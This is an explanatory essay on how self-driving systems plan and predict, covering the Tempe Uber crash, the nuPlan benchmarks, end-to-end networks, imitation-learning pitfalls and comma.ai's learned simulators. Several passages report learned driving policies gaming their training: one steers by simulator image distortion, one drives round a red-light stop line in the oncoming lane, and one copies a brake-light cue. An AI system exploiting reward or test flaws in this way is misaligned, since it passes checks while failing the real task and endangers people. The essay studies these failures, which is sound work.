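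The model is meant to keep a car from ever causing an accident. It can't guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car surrounded on a motorway can't avoid a neighbouring car that swerves into it. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of the model, analyses cars moving in the same direction and in opposite directions separately. It has to assume that a car comes to a full stop before changing gear to reverse.

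### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a Volvo running Uber's own driving software, was travelling at about 44 mph, almost the same speed as the cars in the example above. The timeline below comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which reconstructed what the software had recorded.

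| Seconds before impact | Classification | Forecast | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the lane to the left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and travelling along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
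| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Steering plan no longer possible; holds back braking for 1 second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | – | The human operator takes the wheel at 39 mph |

The radar detected her from more than 100 metres away, and the system reported no sensor faults. Even gentle braking at 4 metres per second squared would have stopped the car in about 50 metres. But for more than four seconds, the software predicted that she would stay out of the car's path.

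Several written rules produced those forecasts. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded its tracking history, so a newly labelled bicycle had no past positions to show that it was moving across the road. The software treated objects labelled "other" as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian. It gave pedestrians a goal of crossing the road only if they were near a crosswalk, although it could predict a crossing from a pedestrian's movement if the label stayed the same.

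Other rules governed the last 1.2 seconds. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would cause violent braking, so the software waited 1 second whenever avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. This gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the software didn't alert the operator when the wait began. If the car still couldn't avoid the collision within those limits, the software didn't brake hard to reduce the force of the impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes couldn't prioritize competing commands.

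The forecasting faults were in the world model, where that term means a record of the scene and a forecast of traffic. Engineers had written that model, and its errors came from rules about what to forget and what to expect. The pause before braking and the failure to brake when the car couldn't avoid a crash were faults in the rules for action. Labelling the system "rule-based" or "model-based" would not have separated these two groups of faults.

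We estimate that removing only the pause would have slowed the car by about 8 mph, because the brakes needed 7 / 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted force under the old limit and only 1.2 seconds were available. In simulation, Volvo's own emergency braking began 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, partly because the slower car gave her time to get clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but in a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, the standard car also either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

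Uber later changed both groups of rules. The revised software kept an object's history when its label changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and braked without a pause. In Uber's simulation of the crash, it identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, began braking more than 4 seconds before it, and avoided her. Correcting the world model therefore gained far more time than removing the pause could have.

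The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while she streamed a video on her phone. It named Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators had occasionally met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, but the design assumptions left out such crossings.

Autoware still makes some of the same choices in milder forms. Its tracker estimates the speed of unknown objects but, by default, doesn't pass it on to other programs. If a person's label switched between vehicle, unknown and bicycle, as Herzberg's did, the tracker would also start new tracks under its matching table, although the old ones would last for up to a second.

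### The rule-based planner that won nuPlan

Developers of learned planners often justify their work by arguing that written rules generalise poorly. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) tested that claim in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* using nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Each test lasts 15 seconds. In the closed-loop versions, the planner drives one car while the others either repeat their recorded movements ("non-reactive") or respond to the traffic ahead ("reactive"). The score, out of 100, combines progress, comfort, time to collision and obedience to the speed limit, and usually falls to zero if the planner is at fault in a collision.

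The oldest planner in the comparison was the Intelligent Driver Model, a car-following rule from 2000:

acceleration = a[1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

On an empty road, the car accelerates at nearly its maximum rate, a. It eases off as its speed v approaches the target v₀ or as the gap s shrinks towards the safety margin s\*. For example, with a = 1, δ = 4, v = 10, v₀ = 15 and a gap twice the margin, it accelerates at about 0.55 metres per second squared. If the gap shrinks to the margin, the car brakes gently.

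Dauner and colleagues extended this rule into a planner called PDM-Closed. It follows the centre line of a lane on the route and forecasts that every other road user will keep the same speed and direction for 8 seconds. It then generates 15 proposals by combining five target speeds with three sideways positions, simulates each for 4 seconds, and scores them for safety, progress and comfort. It follows the highest-scoring proposal, or brakes hard if even that one would lead to a collision within 2 seconds.

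| Planner | Type | Closed loop, reactive | Closed loop, non-reactive | Open loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Written | 92 | 93 | 42 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | Written | 77 | 76 | 38 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 72 | 73 | 64 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 55 | 59 | 83 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 50 | 53 | 82 |
| PDM-Open | Learned | 54 | 50 | 86 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Both | 92 | 93 | 84 |

These results come from 1,118 scenarios. Even the car-following rule beat every purely learned planner in closed loop. PDM-Open, a small network that received only the lane's centre line and the car's own motion, and nothing about other traffic, had the best open-loop score. PDM-Hybrid used a network to adjust the part of the path more than 2 seconds ahead. The simulator's controller does not use that part, so the car drove exactly as it did with PDM-Closed, but PDM-Hybrid's open-loop score was twice as high.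 An early version of PDM-Hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan challenge against 24 other teams.

The winning planner was written by hand, but it also predicted what other road users would do. When Dauner and colleagues removed this forecast, the planner's reactive score fell from 92 to 86. It still beat the plain car-following rule, so comparing several proposals also helped, even with a poor forecast. The original forecast was very simple and didn't account for other drivers responding to the car.

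The test suited this planner in several ways. The simulator supplied the exact position and speed of every road user, so the confusion over labels in Tempe could not have occurred. The planner's scoring function closely resembled the benchmark's own. In the reactive tests, the other cars also ran on the Intelligent Driver Model. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents the benchmark, calls this a possible unfair advantage for the car-following rule, though it doesn't explain the equally high non-reactive scores. PDM-Closed couldn't change lanes, and Dauner and colleagues did not specifically test unfamiliar towns or new types of scenario. They showed that rules could beat the networks of 2023 in ordinary recorded traffic, but not that rules cope better with novel conditions.

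### Learned planners since 2023

Learned planners have since taken the lead on nuPlan. In 2025, *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* presented Diffusion Planner, a network for closed-loop driving that needs no written rules to refine its output. Its developers criticized earlier learned planners for depending heavily on rule-based fallbacks. By April 2026, according to *Mosaic* (2026), a version of FlowDrive, which also learns to generate paths from examples, had overtaken earlier learned and hybrid planners to become the best open-source planner on nuPlan. *Mosaic* still describes PDM-Closed's closed-loop results as strong, and combines PDM-Closed with FlowDrive in one system.

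Autoware also includes Diffusion Planner as its optional learned planner. Autoware (2026) lists versions from January and March 2026 and a newer, undated one. The Japanese company TIER IV trained them on real and synthetic driving data. The network produces the car's path and forecasts for other road users together, so it takes over prediction as well as planning. But its inputs are still the tracked objects, the map, the route and the traffic-light states. If the hand-written tracker drops a hidden cyclist after a second, the learned planner no longer receives data about that cyclist either.

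Autoware 2.0.0 still uses a written planner by default, although it detects objects from lidar with a learned model. Its new architecture lets several planners propose paths and a selector choose among them, but the learned planner produces only one path by default. The code also includes a safety gate to reject paths that break traffic-light or crosswalk rules, but version 2.0.0 doesn't launch it.

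Autoware's developers plan to gradually replace the modules that follow written rules with neural networks. They expect learned planners to handle merging and giving way better than written rules do, because both depend on negotiation that is hard to write down. Their code already includes a single network, trained in a simulator, that turns six camera images into a path. It is switched off by default. The developers warn that such a network is hard to debug and validate because it has no separate list of objects to inspect.

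## End-to-end networks and the shortcuts they learn

People use "end-to-end" for three designs. The first is a network that turns camera images straight into a path, like the one in Autoware's code. The second is a chain of readable modules that engineers train together. Some writers also apply the term to a learned planner that gets its information about the road from separately trained perception, such as Autoware's Diffusion Planner. That use is loose, because training doesn't use driving errors to adjust the perception.

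### One network from camera to steering wheel

In 2016, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA trained a network to steer a car using images from a single front camera. They called the system DAVE-2 in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), but it is better known as PilotNet, the name used in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020). The network controlled only the steering. It received one image at a time and kept no memory, so it was a reactive policy.

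The engineers had about 72 hours of human driving and used only the parts where the driver stayed in lane. On a typical drive from NVIDIA's office in Holmdel, New Jersey, the network steered for about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns onto other roads. It also drove 10 miles of motorway without an intervention. On an unpaved road, the network's internal activity clearly showed the road's outline, although nobody had labelled road edges in the training images.

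### How a driving error changes perception

A network with only two steps is enough to show how this happens. Suppose the first step multiplies a measurement from the image, x, by a weight w₁ to estimate how sharply the road bends, z. The next step multiplies z by a weight w₂ to produce the steering command, a:

z = w₁x

a = w₂z

If the human driver steered a\*, the error is E = (a − a\*)². Backpropagation, the standard way to train networks, calculates how quickly E changes as each weight changes:

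∂E/∂w₂ = 2(a − a\*)z

∂E/∂w₁ = 2(a − a\*)w₂x

With x = 2, w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 3, the estimated bend is 1 and the steering command is 3. If the human steered 2, the results are 2 for w₂ and 12 for w₁. Training then reduces the error by subtracting a small fraction of each result, say a hundredth, from its weight. w₂ becomes 2.98, w₁ becomes 0.38 and the command falls to about 2.26. The steering error has changed how the network estimates the bend, although no label gave the true bend. PilotNet's training did the same through many more layers.

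In a chain of readable modules, the estimate also has a label. If the label puts the bend at 1.2, the extra error (z − 1.2)² changes the result for w₁ by −0.8, from 12 to 11.2. Raising the estimate would reduce the label error but increase the steering error, so training has to compromise. If engineers train perception separately, the label alone determines w₁, and the steering error can change only w₂.

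### UniAD's chain of modules

The best-known jointly trained chain is UniAD, which Guan and colleagues describe as a conceptual turning point. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes its modules, which track road users, map the lanes, and forecast each road user's path and which patches of ground will be occupied. A planner then produces the car's path. The modules pass each other lists of numbers that can hold more than an object's position and size, but engineers can still decode them into tracks, lanes and forecasts. UniAD therefore contains a world model in two senses, as a record of the scene and as a forecast of traffic.

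Hu and colleagues first trained tracking and mapping for six passes through the data, then trained all the modules together for 20 more. The full chain had an average collision rate of 0.43%, compared with 0.77% for a network that only planned and 0.94% for one that did every task but gave each a separate, unconnected output. None of these versions had separately trained modules, so the comparison supports connecting the modules but doesn't show that joint training beats separate training.

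UniAD also includes a written cost function, which shifts the finished path away from ground the network predicts will be occupied. In another comparison, this adjustment cut the collision rate three seconds ahead from 1.39% to 1.05%, while moving the path slightly further from the human driver's. These were all open-loop results. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) noted that nobody had yet demonstrated UniAD in closed loop.

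### Why small errors compound

The basic imitation objective is the same for all three designs:

π̂ = the policy π that minimises E[ℓ(s, π)], with s drawn from d\*

In this formula, s is a situation on the road, d\* is the range of situations the expert driver meets, ℓ is the penalty for acting differently from the expert, and E is the average. Using d\* causes a problem because the network, once it is driving, meets the situations its own actions lead to rather than those the expert meets.

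Suppose a network makes 10 decisions a second and gets one in a thousand wrong in situations like those in its training data, so ε = 0.001. In the worst case, its first error takes the car somewhere so unfamiliar that every later decision is wrong too. The expected number of wrong decisions over T steps is then roughly εT²/2. The exact value is about 4.9 over 10 seconds (100 steps) and about 18.8 over 20 seconds, so doubling the time nearly quadruples the errors. A network that recovered after each error would average εT wrong decisions, which is 0.1 in 10 seconds and 0.2 in 20.

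*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the general result. If a system imitating an expert driver has an error rate of ε in the situations the expert encounters, and each of T steps carries a penalty between 0 and 1, the system's total penalty can exceed the expert's by up to εT². In some problems, the penalty does grow with the square of T.

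Their remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), lets the learner drive and asks the expert what the right action would have been in each situation the learner reached. It adds the answers to the training data, retrains the learner, and repeats the cycle. The extra loss is then at most uεT, where u is the most that a single error can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If an error adds at most five steps' worth of loss, u is 5 and the bound for the 10-second drive is 0.5. If an error sends the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and DAgger's advantage disappears. Here ε is the learner's error rate in situations it reaches itself, which may be higher than its error rate on recordings.

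Getting a human expert to label thousands of bad situations is hard, and some of those situations are dangerous. For PilotNet, NVIDIA's engineers approximated them with off-centre views from cameras on the left and right of the car, and with other shifts and rotations generated by software. They paired each altered image with the steering that would bring the car back within two seconds. Policies can also be trained in simulation. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) found that a policy trained only on recordings passed 5 of 24 lane-centring tests, while two trained on their own simulated driving passed all 24, despite having larger open-loop errors.

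### Causal confusion

A network can also copy a driver's actions by relying on the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera that films both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light almost perfectly indicates whether the driver is braking, so a network can reach a low training error by braking when the light is on and giving little weight to pedestrians. When the network drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, so it doesn't brake. If engineers cover the dashboard, the network has to rely on its view of pedestrians to decide when to brake.

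The brake light example is a thought experiment, but de Haan and colleagues tested the idea on two simple control tasks and three Atari games. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, with and without information about the expert's previous action. In the games, this information was a small number in the corner of the screen. The networks that received it either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well or never caught up. In Pong, the extra information reduced error on held-out demonstrations but led to worse play.

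Wang and colleagues ran a driving experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's past positions predicted the expert's actions better than one that didn't, but it drove about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other network. The collision counts varied widely, and the experiment did not establish that causal confusion was the reason. The results are consistent with it, though, because past positions reveal what the driver was just doing, which is usually what the driver does next.

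The remedy first trains one network on many random selections of its inputs, so that it can act with any of them hidden. The network then plays the game, and the software keeps the selection that earns the most reward. With 30 inputs there are about a billion selections, so the software estimates the value of each input separately instead of trying every selection. On the two control tasks, it found the true causes within a few tens of trial runs. In Pong, the network recovered nearly all the performance it had lost, and the selected inputs described the ball and paddles but not the added number.

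This was far removed from driving in real traffic. The method needs inputs that each describe a separate feature of the scene, which camera pixels don't, and trial runs in which mistakes are harmless. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) also points out that de Haan and colleagues had added the misleading information themselves. It focuses on the common case in which a network repeats its previous action, and offers a remedy that uses only recordings.

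### ChauffeurNet and the limits of plain imitation

Researchers at Waymo encountered both problems in a system intended for real roads. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes a planner trained on 30 million examples, about 60 days of continuous driving. A separate perception system gave the planner simple overhead pictures of the map, traffic lights, route, nearby road users and the car's own recent positions. From these, the planner produced a path for the next two seconds. Plain imitation of the examples wasn't enough, even though the planner didn't have to handle perception.

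One fault resembled the brake-light shortcut. In the recordings, a car that is about to stop at a stop sign is already slowing down, so a network can learn to continue the slowdown without using the sign. When that network drives by itself, it never starts to slow down and runs the stop sign. Bansal and colleagues addressed this by hiding the car's past positions in half of the training examples.

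To counter compounding errors, Bansal and colleagues shifted the car by up to half a metre in some examples, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and drew a smooth path back to the original route. Some of these altered paths hit other cars or left the road. The researchers added penalties for both, because the recordings contained no crashes. They also switched off the imitation penalty in a random half of the examples, so the network learned only from the other penalties in those cases.

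Bansal and colleagues started a simulated car off-centre before a bend in 20 different ways. The planner trained by imitation alone, with its past positions sometimes hidden, never recovered, while the full version recovered all 20 times. Near a parked car, the full version collided in 10% of trials and the other versions in about half. The full version stopped when there was a stop sign and didn't when the sign was removed, so it was responding to the sign. The imitation-only planner nevertheless had lower open-loop error than the full version.

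The full version also drove a real car, although Bansal and colleagues conceded that it wasn't yet fully competitive with other planning methods. It sometimes drove too aggressively in rare situations, such as overtaking a slow vehicle. They expected that improving it further would require extensive practice in simulation, perhaps with reinforcement learning.

### What reinforcement learning has fixed

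Reinforcement learning should help with both faults, because the network trains on situations that its own driving creates and loses reward when a shortcut leads to a crash. *PerlAD* (2026) makes this argument about causal confusion. *ReCogDrive* (2025) describes a planner that matched expert paths closely after imitation learning but still often collided or left the road, so its developers trained it further, using a simulator's safety and comfort scores as the reward. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (late 2025) still called causal confusion a persistent challenge.

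The clearest measurements come from Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*. They used reinforcement learning to train a small "teacher" that received exact positions from a simulator. A larger network then drove every car in the simulated scenes using only images, and the teacher supplied the action to imitate in each situation the larger network reached. This is DAgger with a software expert that can be queried millions of times. Finally, they adapted the larger network's perception to real camera images.

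In HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator built from real street scenes, plain imitation scored 18.6 out of 100. Ordinary DAgger, with one learner among other traffic, scored 30.1, and the version in which the learner drove every car scored 33.2. All three used the same network design, so this is good evidence that practice in situations the learner creates reduces compounding errors. A stronger design that compares 64 possible paths gained much less, scoring 35.7 after imitating humans and 38.5 with the new training.

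In the most difficult scenes, where other cars try to cause collisions, the version of the stronger design trained to imitate humans scored 32.5, against 21.6 for the other version. Rowe and colleagues found that the imitation-trained version tended to drive fast and so outran the attacking cars, while the other gave way and often got stuck. Across all the scenes, the imitation-trained version's average collision speed was 5.3 metres per second, against just under 2 for the other. The simulator used in training reduced the world to boxes, lines and coloured lights, so the network couldn't practise handling debris or bad weather.

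Rewards can create new shortcuts. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, followed the approach of Gigaflow, a system that reportedly drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between collisions or departures from the road. They trained their planners on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and penalised them for crossing the stop line at a red light. The line covered only the lane entering the junction, so one planner sometimes drove round it in the oncoming lane. This manoeuvre accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected. Most of the rest occurred because training and the test had different rules for cars already past the line.

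The planners also ran stop signs, which the reward didn't penalise because Tartu has far more yield signs. In 62% of the 117 cases that Sisask and colleagues watched, there was no other vehicle to yield to, but in 14% the car failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. Their two planners scored about 30 out of 100 on a standard driving test where Gigaflow scored 93, although one of them collided about as rarely as Gigaflow. *SPACeR* (2025) describes another drawback of training a planner against copies of itself. The resulting driving can differ from human driving and make it hard to coordinate safely with people.

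Developers are using reinforcement learning anyway. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes further training of an end-to-end driver inside a learned simulator. The published results show much better recovery from errors, but they provide less evidence about causal confusion, because a higher driving score doesn't show which cues the network relies on. ChauffeurNet's test of removing the stop sign addressed that question more directly.

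### Is joint training worth it?

The main argument for joint training is that an interface between modules can discard useful information. A list of boxes doesn't record which way a pedestrian is looking or whether a parked car's front wheels are turned towards the road. Joint training uses planning errors to adjust perception, so it can preserve such details when they improve the driving. Bojarski and colleagues added that people choose intermediate tasks such as lane detection because they are easy to understand, which doesn't guarantee the best driving. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) supports their view with a network that does without UniAD's resource-intensive modules and hand-made 3D labels. Its open-loop collision rate three seconds ahead was 0.43%, against 0.71% for UniAD.

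But discarding information can help, as covering the dashboard does in the brake-light example. Because ChauffeurNet's overhead pictures were simple, Bansal and colleagues could also easily alter them to create near-misses and crashes, which would have been much harder with raw camera images.

Supporters also expect end-to-end networks to keep improving as they receive more data. Rowe and colleagues cite several studies that found predictable gains. In their own simulator, however, plain imitation stopped improving after about 100 million steps, while the network that practised in its own situations kept improving.

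Critics of joint training object that the resulting networks are hard to inspect. Bojarski and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't cleanly divide PilotNet into a part that perceives and a part that steers. UniAD's readable outputs partly address this objection, because an engineer can check whether the tracker found a cyclist. However, Hu and colleagues report cases where the planned path remained reasonable even though the tracker had missed an object. That is good for safety, but it means the readable outputs don't fully explain the path. In the system that Goff and colleagues describe, the network's lane lines are displayed but not used for steering.

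It is also hard to correct one behaviour of an end-to-end network without changing others. In Autoware, an engineer can make the software keep hidden objects for longer by editing one number. In the two-step network above, the correction for x = 2 also changed the steering for x = 1 from 1.5 to about 1.13, and would have done so even if 1.5 was right. Real networks have far more weights and can separate situations better, but correcting one behaviour can still change others.

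Engineers can limit the side effects of retraining. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) improved the steering of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, without retraining its vision. They adjusted only the later layers and trained the network to reproduce its old outputs for other tasks, so that it could still follow the car ahead. The final training took one hour on a single graphics processor, changed the weights by 3.9%, and produced a driver that came third in a 2026 NVIDIA competition. A small change in the weights can still cause a large change in behaviour. For safe speed control, Gao and colleagues also relied on the original network's estimate of the vehicle ahead and a layer of written rules.

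## Learned world models in training and in the car

openpilot, the system that Gao and colleagues retrained, comes from the American company comma.ai, which trains its driving networks inside a simulator that is itself a neural network. The simulator is a world model, but it stays in the data centre and the car drives without it. Some research planners do the opposite and consult a learned predictor each time they choose a path. Both designs use much the same parts.

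### Compress, predict, decode

An encoder compresses the sensor data into a latent state, a list of numbers whose meaning comes from training. The release notes *openpilot 0.11* describe comma.ai's encoder, which reduces two camera views of 128 by 256 pixels in three colours from 196,608 numbers to 16,384. A dynamics model then predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. A decoder turns the predicted state back into images or lidar points if someone needs to look at the result or a camera-based network has to drive in it.

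*Learning to Drive (L2D) as a Low-Cost Benchmark for Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a small version with only 30 numbers in its state. It computes that state in two ways:

with a new image: p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

without one: q(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

The upper formula updates the state estimate. The lower one omits the observation oₜ, so the software can apply it repeatedly to predict future states. Another network predicts the reward for each state, and the driving policy trains on these imagined sequences.

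Developers can train a dynamics model without hand-made labels, because the next few seconds of any recording supply the right answer. Some never decode the predicted latent state. A Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA) compares that state with the encoding of what actually came next, so it does not have to predict every leaf and reflection. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a driving planner on this principle in *ActWorld-JEPA*.

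### Three uses of the same predictor

Developers most often use a learned world model as a simulator for training or testing a separate driving network. That network may be very simple. *Learning to drive from a world on rails* (2021) used a learned model to calculate how the car would move under different actions while everything else repeated its recorded movements. It then used those calculations to train a reactive policy, which made no forecasts while driving.

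Prediction can also serve as an extra training task. *Latent-WAM* (2026) trains its network to minimise

L = L_traj + αL_align + βL_wm + γL_ego

L_traj penalises departures from an expert's path, and L_wm penalises errors in predicting the future scene. The other two terms concern the geometry of the scene and the car's own future motion, and α, β and γ are weights. The prediction error changes the encoder in the same way that the steering error changed the estimated bend in the two-step network. An encoder that discards a cyclist's speed makes the next scene harder to predict, so training favours keeping that information. The software does not use the predictor while the car is driving. The developers argue that the encoder has by then learned what it needs about motion.

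An onboard predictor runs while the car is driving. The planner generates several paths, forecasts what would follow from each, and uses the forecasts to choose among them.

| Use | When the predictor runs | What drives the car |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator, as in openpilot | Training and testing | A separate network |
| Extra training task, as in *Latent-WAM* | Training | A network shaped by the task |
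| Onboard predictor, as in *ActWorld-JEPA* | Training and every driving decision | A planner that consults the predictor |

Only an onboard predictor gives the car a world model in the strong sense, an action-conditioned predictor that it can consult on the road.

### comma.ai's two simulators

A policy trained only on recordings drifts out of its lane, so Goff and colleagues built two simulators, one that uses geometry and one that uses a neural network.

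The geometric version, which they call reprojective, redraws real video as if the camera had been somewhere else. It relies on an estimate of how far away each point in the image is. When a camera moves sideways by d metres, a point at distance Z shifts across the image by

shift = fd / Z

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With f = 500 and a move of 1 metre, a point 10 metres away shifts by 50 pixels and one 50 metres away by 10. If the software puts the nearer point at 12.5 metres instead of 10, it shifts that point by only 40 pixels, and the object is drawn in the wrong place. The software also has to invent whatever the original camera couldn't see. Reflections cause trouble, especially at night, and a neighbouring driver never reacts when the simulated car swerves. To keep the errors small, Goff and colleagues usually limited the simulated car to within 4 metres of the recorded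 position.

A four-metre limit leaves plenty of room for steering within a lane, but not for changing speed. A car that brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, is 4 metres behind its recorded position after 2 seconds. According to *openpilot 0.11*, this limit is why earlier networks did not reliably settle at a reasonable motorway speed.

The learned simulator has no such geometric limit. The version behind release 0.11 has 2 billion parameters and was trained on 2.5 million minutes (about 42,000 hours) of driving. Given two seconds of past video and the car's movement, it generates up to seven seconds of new video, one frame at a time. On a single graphics processor it produces 12.2 frames a second, more than twice the 5 frames a second needed for real time.

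### Training with knowledge of the future

Training the policy requires a record of what it should have done, as well as realistic video. Goff and colleagues added an output to the learned simulator, meant to propose the right path, and trained it on human driving. As with plain imitation, the proposed path didn't lead back to the middle of the lane.

Their solution, future anchoring, gives the simulator some frames from later in the recording. These frames show where the car ends up, so the simulated path has to lead there from the car's current position. In their demonstration, the simulated car moves half a metre to the left on command, and the anchored simulator then brings it back to the recorded position.

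The policy drives in the simulator without receiving those future frames. Random errors in steering, pedals and timing are added to its actions, and at each step it trains towards the action that the simulator outputs with access to the future frames. Copies of the latest policy generate new drives throughout training. This is close to DAgger, with the anchored simulator in place of the human expert.

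Goff and colleagues show simulations in which a traffic light turns green because the anchor frames require it. This side effect of anchoring does little harm when the aim is to teach a car to return to its lane. But it would mislead a developer who wanted to find out what happens when the car fails to stop at a red light, since the simulator can change the light to fit the ending.

The driving policies from both simulators passed every lane-centring test, so those tests can't show which simulator is better. The best evidence for the learned simulator is the later improvement in speed control. *openpilot 0.11* shows the new network choosing a motorway speed more confidently from a range of starting speeds. It also reports that users of the early test version now prefer learned speed control to the older cruise control, though their preference doesn't measure safety.

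### How the policy cheated

The geometric simulator treats the human's recorded path as correct and redraws frames only when the car is off that path. Redrawing distorts the image, so any distortion shows that the car is off the path, and the direction of the distortion shows which way to steer. Some of comma.ai's early policies learned to steer by the distortion instead of the road. They recovered perfectly in simulation, but real camera images never have this distortion. On a real road, those policies therefore behaved as though the car was always exactly where it should be, and didn't correct its drift.

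This is the same problem as the brake light on the dashboard, except that the misleading cue came from the training method. More practice in the same simulator would only have strengthened the reliance on that cue.

comma.ai's countermeasure restricts how much information can pass from the images to the policy. The engineers first train the vision network on real, undistorted recordings while adding random noise to its output. Noise blurs fine distinctions. A number whose useful variation has three times the variance of the noise can carry at most ½ log₂(1 + 3) = 1 bit. According to *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis*, an independent reading of the public code, the whole output carries about 700 bits. Two uncompressed camera views at the simulator's resolution contain about 1.6 million. Training has to spend those few bits on whatever helps to predict a human's path, and since the recordings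 contain no distortion, it has no reason to spend any on that. Only afterwards does the smaller steering network train in the simulator.

The drawback is that the 700 bits may omit a rarely useful detail, such as a piece of debris. *openpilot 0.11* concedes that the risk of cheating held back improvements to the policy, but argues that a learned simulator removes this risk as long as the policy is smaller than the simulator. That claim seems too strong, because Ha and Schmidhuber's controller was tiny compared with its learned simulator and still learned to exploit flaws that the real game didn't have. The comma.ai policy may be less prone to this because it is trained to copy suggested actions rather than maximize reward, but then the protection comes from the training objective, not the policy's size.

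### What runs in an openpilot car

The public code contains the vision and policy networks that run on the device. The *Codebase Analysis* found that the code for training the world model is in comma.ai's internal systems. A companion piece, *comma.ai openpilot*, dates release 0.11 to March 2026 and also says that the world model is not on the device.

The onboard policy is a small network with two seconds of context, or ten frames, so it isn't purely reactive. But a cyclist who has been hidden behind a van for three seconds no longer appears in its input. The vision network's lane lines are used only for display, while its estimate of the car ahead is also used as a fallback.

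How much of the driving is learned depends on a setting. According to *openpilot 0.10*, the notes for the release that first used the world model in training, a network steers in both modes. In Experimental mode, a network also controls the speed. In the standard Chill mode, openpilot follows the car ahead using a conventional policy, though a network detects that car. The detector's training also depends on a filter the engineers set. It had been excluding 78% of low-speed frames from training for this task, and they cut that to 52% to improve the detection of stopped cars.

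Earlier versions of openpilot contained a more explicit predictor. Their network estimated where a human would be driving, and a model predictive control program worked out how to get there, using a hand-written model of the car's motion. Release 0.10 finished removing that program from steering in both modes and from speed control in Experimental mode. The software in the car thus became less predictive as comma.ai made the training more predictive, although someone told only that openpilot "uses a world model" would probably assume the opposite.

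Written rules still limit the networks. *Safety*, a page of openpilot's documentation, requires that the driver can always take over by pressing the brake or the cancel button. It also limits the steering so that moving the car 1 metre sideways takes at least 0.9 seconds. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* points out that these protections don't depend on any neural network, so people can modify the networks without weakening the protections.

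Doing nothing is a safe option at Level 2 only if the driver is paying attention, though the same document says it is always safe. A limit on sudden movements can stop a network from jerking the wheel, but it can't add braking that the network didn't command. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, is investigating openpilot after five crashes into stopped vehicles that killed three people.

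### Simulators at Waymo and Wayve

comma.ai's simulator mostly replays ordinary driving with small changes. Waymo wants to generate events that its cars have never recorded. Its Waymo World Model, announced in February 2026, adapts Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind that generates interactive 3D environments. Genie 3 learned from a huge and varied collection of videos, so it can produce a tornado or an elephant in the road. Waymo's further training taught it to generate matching lidar data as well as camera images, in the form that Waymo's own sensors would deliver.

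Engineers can control the simulation in three ways. They can change the car's actions, for example to find out whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of giving way. They can rearrange the roads, traffic signals and other road users, or use written instructions to change the weather, the time of day or the whole scene. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation. Long scenes require more computation and their quality becomes less stable, so Waymo uses a more efficient variant for them.

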